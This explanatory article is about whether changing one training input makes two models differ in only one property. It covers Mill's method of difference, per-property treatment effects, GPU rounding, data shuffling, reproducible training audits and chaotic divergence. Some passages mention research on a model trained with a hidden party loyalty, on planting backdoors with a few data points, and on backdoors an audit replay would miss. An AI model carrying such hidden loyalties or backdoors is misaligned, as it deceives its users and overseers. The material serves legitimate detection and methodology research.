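# Whether changing one training input guarantees that only one property of the resulting model differs

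## What a comparison of two training runs can show

In a controlled comparison of training runs, researchers train two or more AI models in the same way except for one ingredient, then look for differences between the models. The ingredient may be a dataset, a random seed, a source of feedback or a written statement of how the model should behave. Researchers use these comparisons to find out what an ingredient does, and also to make test material, such as one model with a certain trait and one without it. In both cases, they tend to say that the two models "differ only in" the trait. This phrase claims both that the models differ in the trait and that they differ in nothing else, and the experiment supports the first claim much better than the second.

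### Training and the training recipe

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training sets the numbers inside the function, called weights, of which there are often billions. A program runs the model on a batch of examples, computes how far the outputs are from the target, moves each trainable weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. Some steps, such as shuffling the examples, need random numbers, which come from a generator that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed.

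Developers first train a base model on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it on a smaller, more specific dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, the dataset consists of prompts with example answers, and training raises the probability of those answers. In preference training, people or another model judge the model's answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) reduce the computing resources needed for either kind of fine-tuning. They leave the original weights unchanged and train a small addition to them. The model then uses W + BA in place of a weight matrix W, where B and A are matrices with far fewer entries than W.

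The training recipe is everything an experimenter can control in this process: the architecture, the data and their order, the settings of the optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight changes), the seeds, the software and the hardware. A configuration input is one entry in the recipe. An arm of a comparison is one version of the recipe together with all the runs that use it. A matched pair is two models whose recipes are meant to differ in one configuration input.

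Suppose a developer fine-tunes a chat model twice from the same base and changes only the constitution, a document that sets out how the model should behave. The first constitution has a dozen principles. The second adds one, that the assistant should admit when it does not know something. In each run, a helper model drafts answers to a set of prompts, criticises them against the constitution and rewrites them, and the developer fine-tunes the chat model on the rewritten answers. The prompts, the number of examples, the optimiser settings and the seed stay the same. The added principle should change how often the assistant admits ignorance, which is the intended property. Any other difference it causes, such as longer answers, more refusals or worse arithmetic, is a side effect.

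Real experiments come close to changing only one training input. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the same model, with 7 billion weights, under four constitutions. Three followed schools of ethics (consequentialism, Kantian duty ethics and virtue ethics), and the fourth described an assistant subordinate to humans. Each broadly trained model saw 1,000 examples. Each constitution guided the rewriting of answers to the same prompts, so only the rewritten answers differed. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) made a narrower change in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. Their three constitutions contain the same five rules and differ mainly in the motivation for them. The first gives no reason for the rules, the second presents them as binding because the constitution assigns them, and the third derives four of them from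 the other, a rule to favour America.

### The method of difference

Comparing two training runs that differ in one input uses what the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *A System of Logic, Ratiocinative and Inductive*, called the method of difference. If a case in which a phenomenon occurs and a case in which it does not share every circumstance except one, and that one is present only where the phenomenon occurs, then it is the cause of the phenomenon or an indispensable part of the cause. For example, if circumstances A, B and C lead to effects a, b and c, while B and C alone lead to b and c, then a is the effect of A. Mill also gives the example of a man shot through the heart. We conclude that the shot killed him because he was in full health a moment earlier and nothing else had changed.

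The added principle may make the model admit ignorance more often only because the base model already has some internal record of what it knows. With a different base model, the same principle might have no effect. Comparing the two runs still correctly identifies the principle as an indispensable part of the cause, since the difference would not have arisen without it.

Mill required that the two cases differ only in the factor being tested and in circumstances already known to be immaterial. He thought that nature rarely supplies such pairs, but that an experimenter almost always gets them if the process is short, as when someone takes a bird from its cage and plunges it at once into carbon dioxide. His one reservation was that the effect may come from the means of making the change rather than from the change itself. This could easily happen in the constitution example, where a helper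 model makes the change by rewriting hundreds of answers.

Suppose the condition does hold, and the second model admits ignorance more often. The developer may then conclude that the added principle caused the increase, which is the attribution claim. If the second model also writes longer answers and turns down more requests, the principle caused those changes too, because it is the only circumstance that differs. In Mill's notation, adding A may produce a, d and e, and the method does not limit how many effects one circumstance can have.

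The specificity claim is that the changed input altered the intended property and nothing else. Matching the two recipes perfectly in every other respect does not help establish this. The closer the match, the stronger the reason to count any extra difference as a side effect of the changed input. Mill's lettering makes this easy to overlook because it gives each cause a single effect. He later withdrew a related simplification, noting that one effect can have several causes and that the effects of several causes can merge. One cause can also have several effects, as when a gunshot both wounds someone and makes a noise, but this requires no such correction to the method.

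*LoyalLens*, a small software project by 2vane, illustrates how naturally people pass from the first claim to the second. 2vane compares a control model with one that has a hidden loyalty to a fictional party, after training the two on data that differ in only about 120 answer tokens. A simple classifier that reads the models' activations (the vectors of numbers that a network's layers compute for an input) tells the two apart perfectly, even on prompts that never mention the party. On the project page, 2vane anticipates the objection that any two fine-tuned models might be separable like this, and replies that with so small a difference in the data "nothing else can be driving it".

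If everything else in the two recipes matched, the 120 tokens caused the separation. But the classifier may be detecting something other than loyalty, because the same tokens may also have changed the model's tone or its readiness to recommend anything at all. One could test this by training another pair of models that differs in 120 tokens unrelated to loyalty and checking whether a classifier separates that pair equally well.

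### A treatment effect for each property

König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, state the causal question in the notation of statistics. Let ψ be a training recipe, a a change to it (the treatment), and y an outcome, meaning any property of the finished model that someone cares about. Write y(a) for the outcome under the changed recipe and y(∅) for the outcome under the original one. The recipe-specific treatment effect is

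τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

where E stands for the expected value, the average over the runs that a recipe could produce. If models from the changed arm admit ignorance on 30 per cent of unanswerable questions on average, and models from the original arm on 18 per cent, the effect is 12 percentage points.

The formula has a y in it, so a constitution has no single effect. It has one effect per property. Number the properties y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, with y₁ as the intended one. The attribution claim for the intended property is that τ(a, y₁; ψ) is not zero. The specificity claim requires in addition that

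τ(a, yₖ; ψ) = 0 for every k other than 1.

This list has no natural end, because it includes the properties the developer thought to test and also ones nobody has named, such as a habit of flattering users who mention their profession, or weaker answers in Portuguese. One non-zero entry refutes the specificity claim, but zeros for every tested property don't establish it, because untested properties may still differ. Khursheed and colleagues, for example, found little difference between their three constitutions on evaluations of misalignment, honesty and capability, but that finding doesn't extend to properties those evaluations don't measure.

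The claim that two models differ in only one property is, taken literally, false for nearly every pair. Two models with different weights will almost always assign slightly different probabilities to some token after some prompt, and those probabilities are properties too. Other differences follow from the intended one by definition. For example, an assistant that says "I don't know" more often also uses the word "know" more often. Anyone who makes the claim therefore has to specify which differences count as part of the intended property and how large any other difference must be to matter.

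A training change can alter every model's politeness and still have an average effect of zero. This would happen if the added principle made half of all runs blunter and the other half more polite by the same amount. An experimenter can detect this by also comparing how much politeness varies across runs within each arm.

### Two models or two recipes

König and colleagues distinguish the treatment effect, which is a difference between averages, from the difference measured in a matched pair of one treated run and one control run. The measured difference is only an estimate of the expected difference. In their ideal experiment, the researcher trains many models with the change and many without it, and compares the average outcomes.

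Mill thought two instances, one positive and one negative, were enough, and he wanted repetition mainly to guard against mistakes about the individual facts. This is sound when the circumstances determine the outcome. In training, they do so only if the experimenter holds the seed constant and the hardware produces exactly the same bits each time. Even then, comparing the two models shows only the effect of changing the constitution with that seed. With seed 1, the changed constitution might add 12 points to the rate of admitted ignorance, with seed 2 only 3 points, and with seed 3 it might lower the rate slightly. Each figure would be correct for its own pair of models, but a developer who reported the first as "the effect of the constitution" would mislead people who train with other seeds.

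König and colleagues count the seeds as part of the recipe in their definition, so for a recipe with a fixed seed, the average covers only the noise that nobody controls. A claim about the constitution itself, rather than the constitution with seed 1, requires averaging over seeds as well, as studies with repeated seeds do.

Which of the two differences is relevant depends on what the models are for. A company choosing which of two finished models to release needs to know how those two sets of weights behave, and a difference due to the seed will matter to its users as much as one due to the constitution. A researcher who wants to advise others on how to write constitutions needs the average difference. Khursheed and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they put each constitution through character training only once, so every difference they report between constitutions compares single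 runs. Chance could have produced some of these differences and hidden others.

Limiting the difference to one property is also harder for two particular models than for two training recipes. Anything a single run picks up by chance is a difference between the two models, even if it would disappear in an average over fifty runs.

### Four types of validity

König and colleagues classify the ways an experiment of this kind can fail using four types of validity borrowed from the social sciences. All four concern one treatment and one outcome at a time. A study can therefore satisfy all of them when measuring how often a model admits it doesn't know something, yet provide no information about anything else that changed.

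Statistical validity concerns whether an estimate from a finite sample is reliable. In this comparison, the relevant sample size is the number of training runs, which can easily be confused with the number of test questions. A developer who asks each of two models 100,000 questions learns very precisely how those two models differ, but still has only one run per arm.

An effect has external validity if it carries over to the recipe people care about, which may use a different or much larger base model. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested this for a method that trains a model on documents about its intended behaviour before fine-tuning. Six models were trained on the same two sets of documents, one connecting a liking for cream cheese with affordability and the other connecting it with America. Fine-tuning then either included examples of pro-cream-cheese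 answers or left them out. The effects varied a lot between the six models. In three of them, the versions trained on the America documents were more pro-American without the cream cheese examples than with them. A developer who finds that a constitution has no side effect on one base model therefore has rather weak grounds for expecting none on another.

Construct validity concerns whether the treatment and the measurement represent the things named in the research question. If the question is about honesty, a count of "I don't know" answers may be a poor measure, because a model can give that answer even when it has the knowledge. The treatment can be a poor stand-in too. König and colleagues give an example from privacy research, where experimenters fine-tune a model on sensitive data for several passes because this takes less compute than pretraining, which uses each text once. Repetition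 increases memorisation, so these experiments tend to overstate how much a model would leak. Training a constitution into a small adapter may similarly be a poor stand-in for the full training of a commercial model.

A comparison has internal validity if the treatment caused the measured difference. Comparisons between published models are weak in this respect. Newer models often have newer architectures, but their developers have also tuned the training data more closely to benchmark tasks, so a better score does not show that the architecture helped. Researchers who train a matched pair of models themselves avoid this problem, provided the constitution is the only input that differs.

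## Whether only one input really changed

Researchers usually list the settings for a training run in a text file called a configuration file. Two runs whose files differ in only one line can still differ in other ways, because the training program derives many other quantities from those settings, and the computer's hardware and software also affect the result.

If the developer in the constitution example keeps the constitution the same but raises the batch size from 8 examples to 16, one pass through 1,000 examples takes 63 weight updates instead of 125. Suppose the learning rate, which scales the size of each update, rises gradually over the first 100 updates. This warm-up then lasts into the second pass instead of ending within the first. Tying the schedule to the amount of text processed prevents this. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) did so in *OPEN-1B*, for a language model they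 designed to let outsiders check its training step by step.

The larger batch can also change the arithmetic. Training is mostly done on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel, and a GPU may add the same numbers in a different order when the batch is larger.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers do most training arithmetic in floating point, a format that keeps a limited number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. For a computer that keeps three digits, 1.00 + 0.004 is 1.004, which rounds to 1.00. Adding another 0.004 leaves 1.00 again. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 is 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. So

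(1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 = 1.00

1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) = 1.01

Floating-point addition is not associative, so the way numbers are grouped can change their sum. Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DASH*, give an example in single precision, which keeps about seven digits: (10⁸ + 10⁻⁶) − 10⁸ gives 0, while 10⁸ − 10⁸ + 10⁻⁶ gives the correct 10⁻⁶. Using more digits makes these rounding errors smaller but does not remove them.

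Long sums occur throughout training, including in every matrix multiplication and in the calculation of the gradient, the list of numbers that gives the direction to move each weight. A GPU splits a long sum among many threads and then combines their partial sums. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) explains that the grouping depends on how many threads share the work and how many numbers each thread holds. Programmers choose these values for speed, or leave the choice to an autotuner, a tool that times several versions of a routine on the machine and keeps the fastest. NVIDIA's standard matrix library selects its method based on the dimensions of the matrices, so the batch size can also affect the grouping. Even a driver update can change the last digits of a result.

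Some routines don't always give exactly the same result, even on one machine. Their threads add partial results to a shared total as they finish, and the finishing order varies. Qiang and colleagues computed the same gradients ten times for attention, the operation with which a language model combines information from different tokens. The largest deviation in each repetition averaged 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ when every token could draw on every other, and 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ when tokens could draw only on earlier ones. When the order of addition was fixed, the deviation was exactly zero. Deviations of this size can grow over thousands of updates.

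### Other hidden inputs

Rounding can differ even when the order of addition is the same. To calculate a × b + c, some hardware rounds after the multiplication and again after the addition, while a "fused" instruction rounds only once, at the end. For example, 1.01 × 1.01 is exactly 1.0201, which rounds to 1.02 at three digits. Subtracting 1.02 gives 0 if the product was rounded first and 0.0001 if it was not. Compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions, choose between these methods differently for different hardware.

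Averages cause a similar problem. An ordinary processor divides by 3, while an NVIDIA GPU may multiply by a stored value of one third. With three digits, 2.00 ÷ 3 is 0.667, but 2.00 × 0.333 is 0.666. Hardware also differs in how it handles subnormal numbers, which are too close to zero for the normal format. Apple's GPUs replace them with zero, whereas ordinary processors and NVIDIA's GPUs keep them by default.

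Setting the same seed does not guarantee the same random numbers. Donaghy and colleagues point out that a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU each produce a different sequence from the same seed. On an NVIDIA GPU, the number a thread receives also depends on how the program divides the work.

The number of GPUs can also affect the data. Conventional software gives each GPU its own portion of the examples and its own random generator, so changing the number of GPUs changes which examples are batched together. A developer who trains the first model on eight GPUs and the second on four, because only four are free, has probably changed the batch order and the rounding, even though the two recipes differ only in the constitution.

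### Adding one document to a dataset

When a researcher adds a document to a dataset to learn what that document does, the order of the other documents can change too. A simple shuffling program picks the first document by drawing a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is 0.7 and there are four documents, it falls in the third of four equal intervals, so the program picks the third document. With five documents, 0.7 falls in the fourth interval, so the program picks the fourth. Later picks change too. The program also draws one more number than before, so any later step that uses the same random number generator, such as randomly switching off parts of the network, receives different numbers.

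Pretraining programs usually then pack the documents, joining them into one long sequence and cutting it into windows of equal length. In OPEN-1B, each window has 4,097 tokens, and a separator token follows every document. Adding a 500-token document near the start therefore moves all later text by 501 tokens. A document that fit in one window may now be split across two, so the model processes its second part without the first. OPEN-1B also lets tokens attend to earlier documents in the same window, so many documents get new neighbours as context. In the model described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese AI company DeepSeek restricts attention to the individual sample. This removes the neighbours' influence, but the window boundaries still shift.

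The number of updates can also change. At a batch size of 8, 1,000 examples fill 125 batches, so adding one example creates a 126th batch containing only one example. If the program averages the error within each batch, that example has eight times the usual weight in its update. A learning rate that falls steadily until the last update also falls slightly more slowly, because there is one more update. Some programs discard incomplete batches instead, and because the shuffle has changed, the discarded example may not be the new one.

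When a model trains on a fixed number of tokens, adding text at one point also pushes other text out at the end. OPEN-1B trained on 400 billion of the roughly 450 billion tokens in its dataset, so a document added early in the sequence would have kept some other text out of training.

If the two models differ, adding the document caused the difference, but it may have done so by changing how the training data was shuffled or packed rather than through its content. A researcher can test this by putting an irrelevant document of the same length in its place.

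Donaghy and colleagues use two techniques that remove some of these complications. One is a counter-based random generator, which calculates the number at position i directly from the seed and i. An ordinary generator updates an internal state with every draw, so one extra draw affects every draw after it. With a counter-based generator, an extra draw in the shuffle doesn't affect the other random steps if they use separate positions. The generator also produces the same numbers on all supported hardware.

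The other technique is a fixed data stream. The program arranges the windows in a single sequence that depends only on the seed and the data files. With R GPUs, window m goes to GPU number m mod R. Changing the number of GPUs changes which GPU processes a window, but not what the window contains or when training uses it. The program also shuffles each data file with a separate random generator, so adding a document to one file doesn't change the order within the others.

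Neither technique stops the new document from changing the order within its own file or shifting the windows after it. Replacing a document with one of the same length in tokens would avoid both problems and keep the number of updates constant. But the experiment would then compare two documents, rather than the presence and absence of one.

### Inputs that change many things at once

Changing one principle in a constitution can change the training data in several ways, even with perfect control over the training program. The chat model in the earlier example trains only on the helper model's rewritten answers, and the helper receives the new principle with every prompt, including prompts about recipes or arithmetic where there is no ignorance to admit. Any answer may therefore become longer or more cautious, or use different examples. The rewritten answers in Del Pinal and colleagues' experiment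 could similarly differ in length and style as well as ethics.

Differences in answer length also affect the training run. If 1,000 answers average 200 tokens, they fill 49 windows of 4,096 tokens, not counting the prompts. If the new principle makes the helper write 230 tokens on average, the answers fill 57 windows. The chat model may then receive more updates per pass, and the longer answers count for more in the total error. Mill's reservation about the means of making a change therefore applies here.

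The helper usually picks each token at random, weighted by the probabilities it computes, so its answers would differ even if the constitution stayed the same. Always taking the most probable token doesn't fully solve this, because other requests in the same batch can change the rounding, which occasionally changes which token is most probable. Yang and colleagues cite measurements in which the accuracy of a model with 7 billion weights varied by up to nine percentage points with the batch size, the number of GPUs and the GPU generation. The same problem can affect the final tests in a comparison, so it is safest to test both models on the same hardware with the same batch size.

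A developer could have the helper rewrite all the answers twice under the original constitution and train a model on each set. The new principle could not have caused any difference between those two models. The developer could also leave the old answer in place wherever the principle doesn't apply and keep the other answers the same length as before. 2vane's two datasets show how narrow a change in the data can be. A narrow edit isolates the principle better but is less like what developers do in practice, where the constitution influences every answer. Swapping the helper for another model would show how much the helper contributes.

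Researchers can more easily separate the components of a compound input when they can count them. In *PDE-OBS*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to reconstruct or forecast physical fields, such as heat, from measurements at some points on a grid. When they raised the share of measured points from 50 to 80 per cent, they drew a new random set, so both the number and the locations changed. To study location alone, they compared four layouts with exactly 8,192 points each. To study number alone, they would have needed to keep the original points and add more, which they list as a further control. A developer can also match two sets of answers by length, but has no comparable count for tone.

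### Auditing the configuration

The easiest way to check a matched pair is to compare every setting in the two configurations, including those nobody meant to change. Xu and colleagues did this for their own experiments. They had trained 49 groups of nine models, with one model per measurement pattern, but had used different numbers of passes and different stopping rules. In 13 of these groups, all nine models came from the original series of runs and had completed 500 passes.

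Within each group, the complete configurations saved with these 117 models differed only in the three entries that had to differ: the name of the run, the measurement pattern and the location of the data folder. The architecture, batch size, optimiser, learning-rate schedule, numerical precision and stopping rule were the same, as were the dataset, the seed and the version of the code.

This check strengthened one of the results. In all 49 groups, including the 13 audited ones, models made larger errors on average with measurement patterns they had not trained on. Differences in training settings therefore cannot explain the result in those 13.

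Xu and colleagues also state that the audit does not establish identical hardware, identical execution time or training that repeats bit for bit. They add that they used a single seed and chose the groups after training. This is a good model for other researchers, because readers can verify a claim such as "the recorded configurations agree except for these three entries". Saying that "the runs differ only in the measurement pattern" is also a claim about drivers, rounding and thread timing, which no configuration file records in full.

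### Determinism and its cost

Controlling the remaining inputs requires determinism or bitwise reproducibility, and Donaghy and colleagues distinguish the two. A computation is deterministic if it gives the same result every time on the same machine with the same software. It is bitwise reproducible if it gives the same bits on different hardware, such as a CPU and a GPU. A training run can therefore be deterministic on each of two machines but produce different weights on them.

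Determinism is often enough for a matched pair. The developer can train the control model twice on one machine and check that the final weights are identical. If they are, and the run with the new constitution uses the same machine and software, chance variation in thread timing cannot explain a difference between the new model and the control. The new answers may alter the size of a batch and so change the arithmetic, but then the new constitution caused that change too. Bitwise reproducibility is necessary when the two runs use different hardware, or when an outsider wants to check them on other equipment.

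Deterministic modes work only under certain conditions. Yang and colleagues report that the mode in PyTorch, a widely used training library, applies only within a single release and platform, and stops with an error if an operation has no deterministic version. Intel's mathematics library gives identical results only if the program, the type of processor instructions and the number of threads stay the same, and fixing the type of instructions can reduce its speed by more than half.

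Determinism slows attention more than it slows most other operations. According to Qiang and colleagues, the deterministic mode of FlashAttention-3, a widely used attention program, can lower throughput by up to 37.9 per cent in the backward pass, the part of training that computes gradients. This happens because groups of threads have to wait their turn to add to each total. Qiang and colleagues reduced the waiting by staggering the work. With three groups and three totals, for instance, the first group handles the totals in the order 1, 2, 3, the second in the order 2, 3, 1 and the third in the order 3, 1, 2, so no two groups need the same total at once. This schedule and its variants made the deterministic backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast. The gain for a whole block of a model was about 5 per cent on average, since attention gradients are only part of the work. Qiang and colleagues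 expect determinism to slow most other operations only slightly.

Yang and colleagues describe the training software for DeepSeek-V4 as deterministic from end to end, and DeepSeek makes much the same claim in *DeepSeek-V4*. The company's engineers gave each GPU processing unit its own place to collect partial sums, which the program then adds in a fixed order. They also replaced NVIDIA's matrix library with their own, so that a token's result does not depend on its position in the batch. They report "minimal performance overhead".

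These are only design descriptions, though. DeepSeek does not compare two complete runs to support them, or claim identical results on different hardware. Its engineers also round some gradients up or down at random to reduce communication, but they don't specify how they generate the random numbers. Donaghy and colleagues warn that such rounding rules out bitwise reproducibility unless a counter-based generator controls it. DeepSeek's training could still be deterministic on its own machines, but the only evidence outsiders have is the company's own account.

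### Replaying a training run

Gensyn built OPEN-1B, a model released in September 2026, to try to make such trust unnecessary. Everyone who wrote the report on it works for Gensyn, which develops methods for verifying machine-learning computations and therefore benefits if developers and users come to expect verification. The model has 1.6 billion weights, and Gensyn trained it on 48 GPUs in 80,957 steps. The company published the dataset, the code, a checkpoint (a saved copy of the training state) for every 100 steps, and a hash for every step. A hash is a short fingerprint of data that almost certainly changes if any bit of the data does.

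An auditor can replay a step on a single device, even a consumer GPU or a laptop processor. Starting from a checkpoint, the audit program reconstructs the windows of text for that step and computes the gradients one after another, where the original run computed them in parallel on 48 GPUs. It adds them in the original order, first across the eight GPUs in each machine and then across the six machines in pairs. It then updates the weights and checks the result against the published hash. Gensyn's library of mathematical operations makes this possible by fixing the order of every sum, never fusing multiplication with addition, and replacing subnormal numbers with zero everywhere because Apple's GPUs do so.

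Making training reproducible slows it considerably. On six machines, ordinary PyTorch processed about 1.14 million tokens per second, while Gensyn's reproducible software processed about 217,000, a factor of 5.2. This comparison understates the slowdown because Gensyn's software did most of its multiplications with 8-bit integers, while PyTorch used 16-bit floating-point numbers. With 16 bits in both, Gensyn's software was about 8.8 times slower on six machines and 12.2 times slower on one. Computing the hashes took another six seconds per step, or 21 per cent of the total time on six machines.

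Gensyn chose 8-bit arithmetic partly to limit this overhead. By the end of training, the model's prediction error differed by about 0.2 nats (units based on the natural logarithm) from that of a 16-bit PyTorch run on the same data. Making the run reproducible thus led the company to use a different training recipe, and an effect measured with that recipe may not carry over to the usual one.

Since no single device could replay the whole run in a reasonable time, Donaghy and colleagues propose that many auditors each certify some of the steps. Their certificates cover the run only if together they include every step. Auditors who checked a random 1 per cent of the steps would have a 1 per cent chance of catching a single altered one. Donaghy and colleagues note that a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. They do not report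 how many steps outsiders have certified. They also call the library of operations proprietary, so auditors depend partly on software from the company they are checking.

If auditors certified every training step, they would know which recipe produced the weights. For two models certified this way, they could confirm that the recipes differed in only one document. This would settle the attribution claim for that pair but not the specificity claim, because replaying the training does not measure how either model behaves.

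An audit can rule out undisclosed data, but it would miss a backdoor hidden among the 332 million published documents, because the replay would reproduce it. Donaghy and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that an audit makes an auditor certain which biases may be present. An audit can also miss programming errors. While developing OPEN-1B, the team found that its attention code was computing gradients of zero for one part of the network, which they noticed only because other gradients had begun to rise slowly. A replay of that faulty version would have matched its hashes.

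## How a small difference grows during training

Suppose the developer in the constitution example trains the control model twice, on two kinds of GPU. After the first update, the two copies' weights may agree to only seven digits because of rounding. By the end of training, the weights may have little in common beyond their starting point. Whether this happens depends on the loss (the error that training reduces), particularly how it curves around the current weights.

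### The growth equation

In plain gradient descent, each update subtracts the gradient, scaled by the learning rate, from the weights:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

Here θ(t) is the list of all weights after t updates, η is the learning rate, L is the loss and ∇L is its gradient. Let a second run have the weights θ(t) + δ(t), where δ(t) is small. Each update changes δ by −η times the difference between the two runs' gradients. For small δ, that difference is approximately Hδ, where H is the curvature matrix, or Hessian, which gives the change in each part of the gradient for a small change in each weight. So

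δ(t+1) ≈ (I − ηH)δ(t)

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged.

Along a direction with curvature h (an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue h), an update multiplies the difference by 1 − ηh. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 5, for example, the factor is 0.5, so the difference halves. It grows in two cases:

- The curvature is negative, so the loss surface bends downwards like a ridge, and two balls on either side of the top roll apart. With h = −0.5 the factor is 1.05.
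- The curvature is above 2/η, which is 20 here. The valley is then so narrow that each update overshoots the bottom and lands higher up the other side. With h = 20.5 the factor is −1.05, so the difference changes sign at every step and also grows by 5 per cent.

If a difference grows by 5 per cent a step, even a rounding error becomes large enough to matter. A difference of 10⁻⁷ reaches size 1 after ln(10⁷)/ln(1.05), or about 330 steps, and OPEN-1B trained for 80,957. If the initial difference were a thousand times smaller, it would reach size 1 only about 142 steps later.

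In practice, a difference usually has some components that grow and others that shrink. *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks* (2026) explains that in a chaotic system, where nearby paths separate exponentially, the fastest-growing direction eventually dominates because almost any difference has some component along it. If 1 per cent of a difference grows by 5 per cent a step and the other 99 per cent shrinks by 5 per cent a step, the growing part is more than 200 times as large as the shrinking part after 100 steps.

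Training often brings the largest curvature close to the 2/η threshold. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, describes experiments by Cohen and colleagues in which the largest curvature rose to about 2/η and stayed near it while the loss kept falling. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability. Farid also trained a small transformer (the kind of network behind most language models). Several curvatures were 5 to 14 per cent above the threshold, yet training did not break down.

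If the two runs also use different data, the equation gains a term:

δ(t+1) ≈ (I − ηH)δ(t) − ηg(t)

Here g(t) is the difference between the gradients that the two datasets would give at the same weights. A new constitution therefore pushes the weights apart at many updates, and training amplifies or damps each push as it would a rounding error. So the final distance between the models is a poor measure of how much the constitution's content mattered.

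### Where the approximation fails

The equation holds only while δ is small. Once the two runs reach different parts of the loss surface, the curvature around one is little help in estimating the gradient at the other. In the example, the calculation stops being useful at roughly step 330, so it gives no good reason to expect the difference to double again 14 steps later.

H also changes at every update, so differences along a given direction may grow at one step and shrink at the next. Multiplying the largest growth factors together therefore gives only an upper limit on the total growth. Most developers use optimisers that rescale the gradient or carry over part of earlier updates, which changes the matrix in the equation. Farid notes that optimisers that adapt the step size for each weight have a similar edge of stability, but it depends on a rescaled curvature.

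### A single bit and forked copies

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, tested the smallest possible change to a network's starting weights. They trained a 14-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, then repeated the run with every source of randomness fixed. They changed only one weight in the first layer, moving it to the next number the 32-bit format can represent. Such a step might change −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313.

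After one pass through the data, the two networks' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points. The gap was 2.33 points after two passes and 10.42 after three, when one network had reached 41.27 per cent and the other 30.85. By the end of training, both were close to 90 per cent accurate. Across 100 runs that each began with a different one-bit change, pairs of finished networks still disagreed on 10.6 per cent of the test pictures on average, compared with 10.7 per cent for networks with entirely different random starting weights.

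The effect depends on the network and the task. Linear models, which have no hidden layer, stayed almost identical after a one-bit change, and none of their test predictions changed. The growth equation helps explain this, because the loss of such a model has no negative curvature and a suitable learning rate keeps ηh below 2. Adding a single hidden layer produced instability. On an easier task, recognising handwritten digits, one-bit changes led to different predictions for 0.30 per cent of test images, compared with 0.56 per cent when all sources of randomness varied.

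In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues studied when during training a network's outcome becomes settled. They trained an image classifier for k steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with a different data order and different random alterations to the pictures. They averaged the two sets of final weights in varying proportions and measured the error of each mixture. The error barrier is the highest error of any mixture minus the average error of the two finished networks. They counted a network as stable if the barrier was below 2 percentage points.

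When Frankle and colleagues made the copies before any training, every network except the smallest had a large barrier, and some mixtures of the copies did no better than random guessing. Copies made later had lower barriers. On CIFAR-10, the network ResNet-20 became stable after 3 per cent of training and VGG-16 after 1.5 per cent. On ImageNet, a much larger picture dataset, ResNet-50 took 20 per cent and Inception-v3 took 16 per cent. Later copies also had less training left in which to drift apart, so they repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments with a full-length run for every copy, and the results barely changed.

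Summers and Dinneen found that final accuracies varied almost as much when networks were trained identically for the first 50 of 500 passes as when randomness was present from the start. This seems to contradict Frankle and colleagues' result, but the two groups measured different things. Two networks with no barrier between them can still differ slightly in accuracy or answer individual questions differently, so the outcome can be settled in Frankle and colleagues' sense while many predictions can still change.

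### Perturbing a run once

Frankle and colleagues exposed their copies to different random influences at every step after the fork, so their experiments could not separate training's sensitivity to a small difference from the effect of the continuing noise. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed this noise. They trained a network to a chosen step, copied it, changed the copy's weights once, and finished both runs with the same data order, the same random alterations and deterministic arithmetic. Without the change to the weights, the two networks ended up identical.

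The size of each perturbation was measured relative to the network's weights at the start of training. Some perturbations followed the gradient of a randomly chosen batch, as if the copy had taken one extra training step, and others pointed in random directions. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a perturbation of 0.01 per cent at the start, or a change to a single weight, was enough to create a large barrier between the finished networks.

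This chaotic phase was brief. The same perturbations produced much smaller barriers when applied after 0.5 per cent of training, and when applied halfway through, only perturbations of about 10 per cent produced any. A longer warm-up and a wider network with fewer layers each made training more stable, but even together they did not remove the barriers caused by perturbations at the start. The effects of batch size and weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) on stability remain unsettled, because the main text and appendix of *The Butterfly Effect* give opposite accounts of them.

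Kwok and colleagues also checked the growth equation and found that neither the distance between the weights nor the barrier grew exponentially over training. The equation predicts that the final difference is proportional to the initial one, but when they fine-tuned a ResNet-50, making the perturbation 1,000 times larger raised the final weight distance only from 39.4 to 40.4. Fast early growth that then levels off would produce this pattern, though Kwok and colleagues did not determine the cause. The equation therefore describes how a separation starts better than it predicts how large the separation becomes.

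Most matched pairs in alignment research start from a trained base model, and fine-tuning is usually more stable than training from random weights. When Kwok and colleagues pretrained ResNet-50 on one image dataset and fine-tuned it on another, perturbations of up to 1 per cent led to barriers of 0.01 or less. But when they fine-tuned MultiBERT, a language model with public checkpoints from throughout its pretraining, on five language tasks, the most heavily pretrained checkpoint had the largest barriers on two of them. Longer pretraining also made OLMo-1B, a text-generating model with about a billion weights, less stable when they fine-tuned it on mathematics problems. A developer therefore can't assume that a well-trained base model will damp small differences.

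### Whether more precision would help

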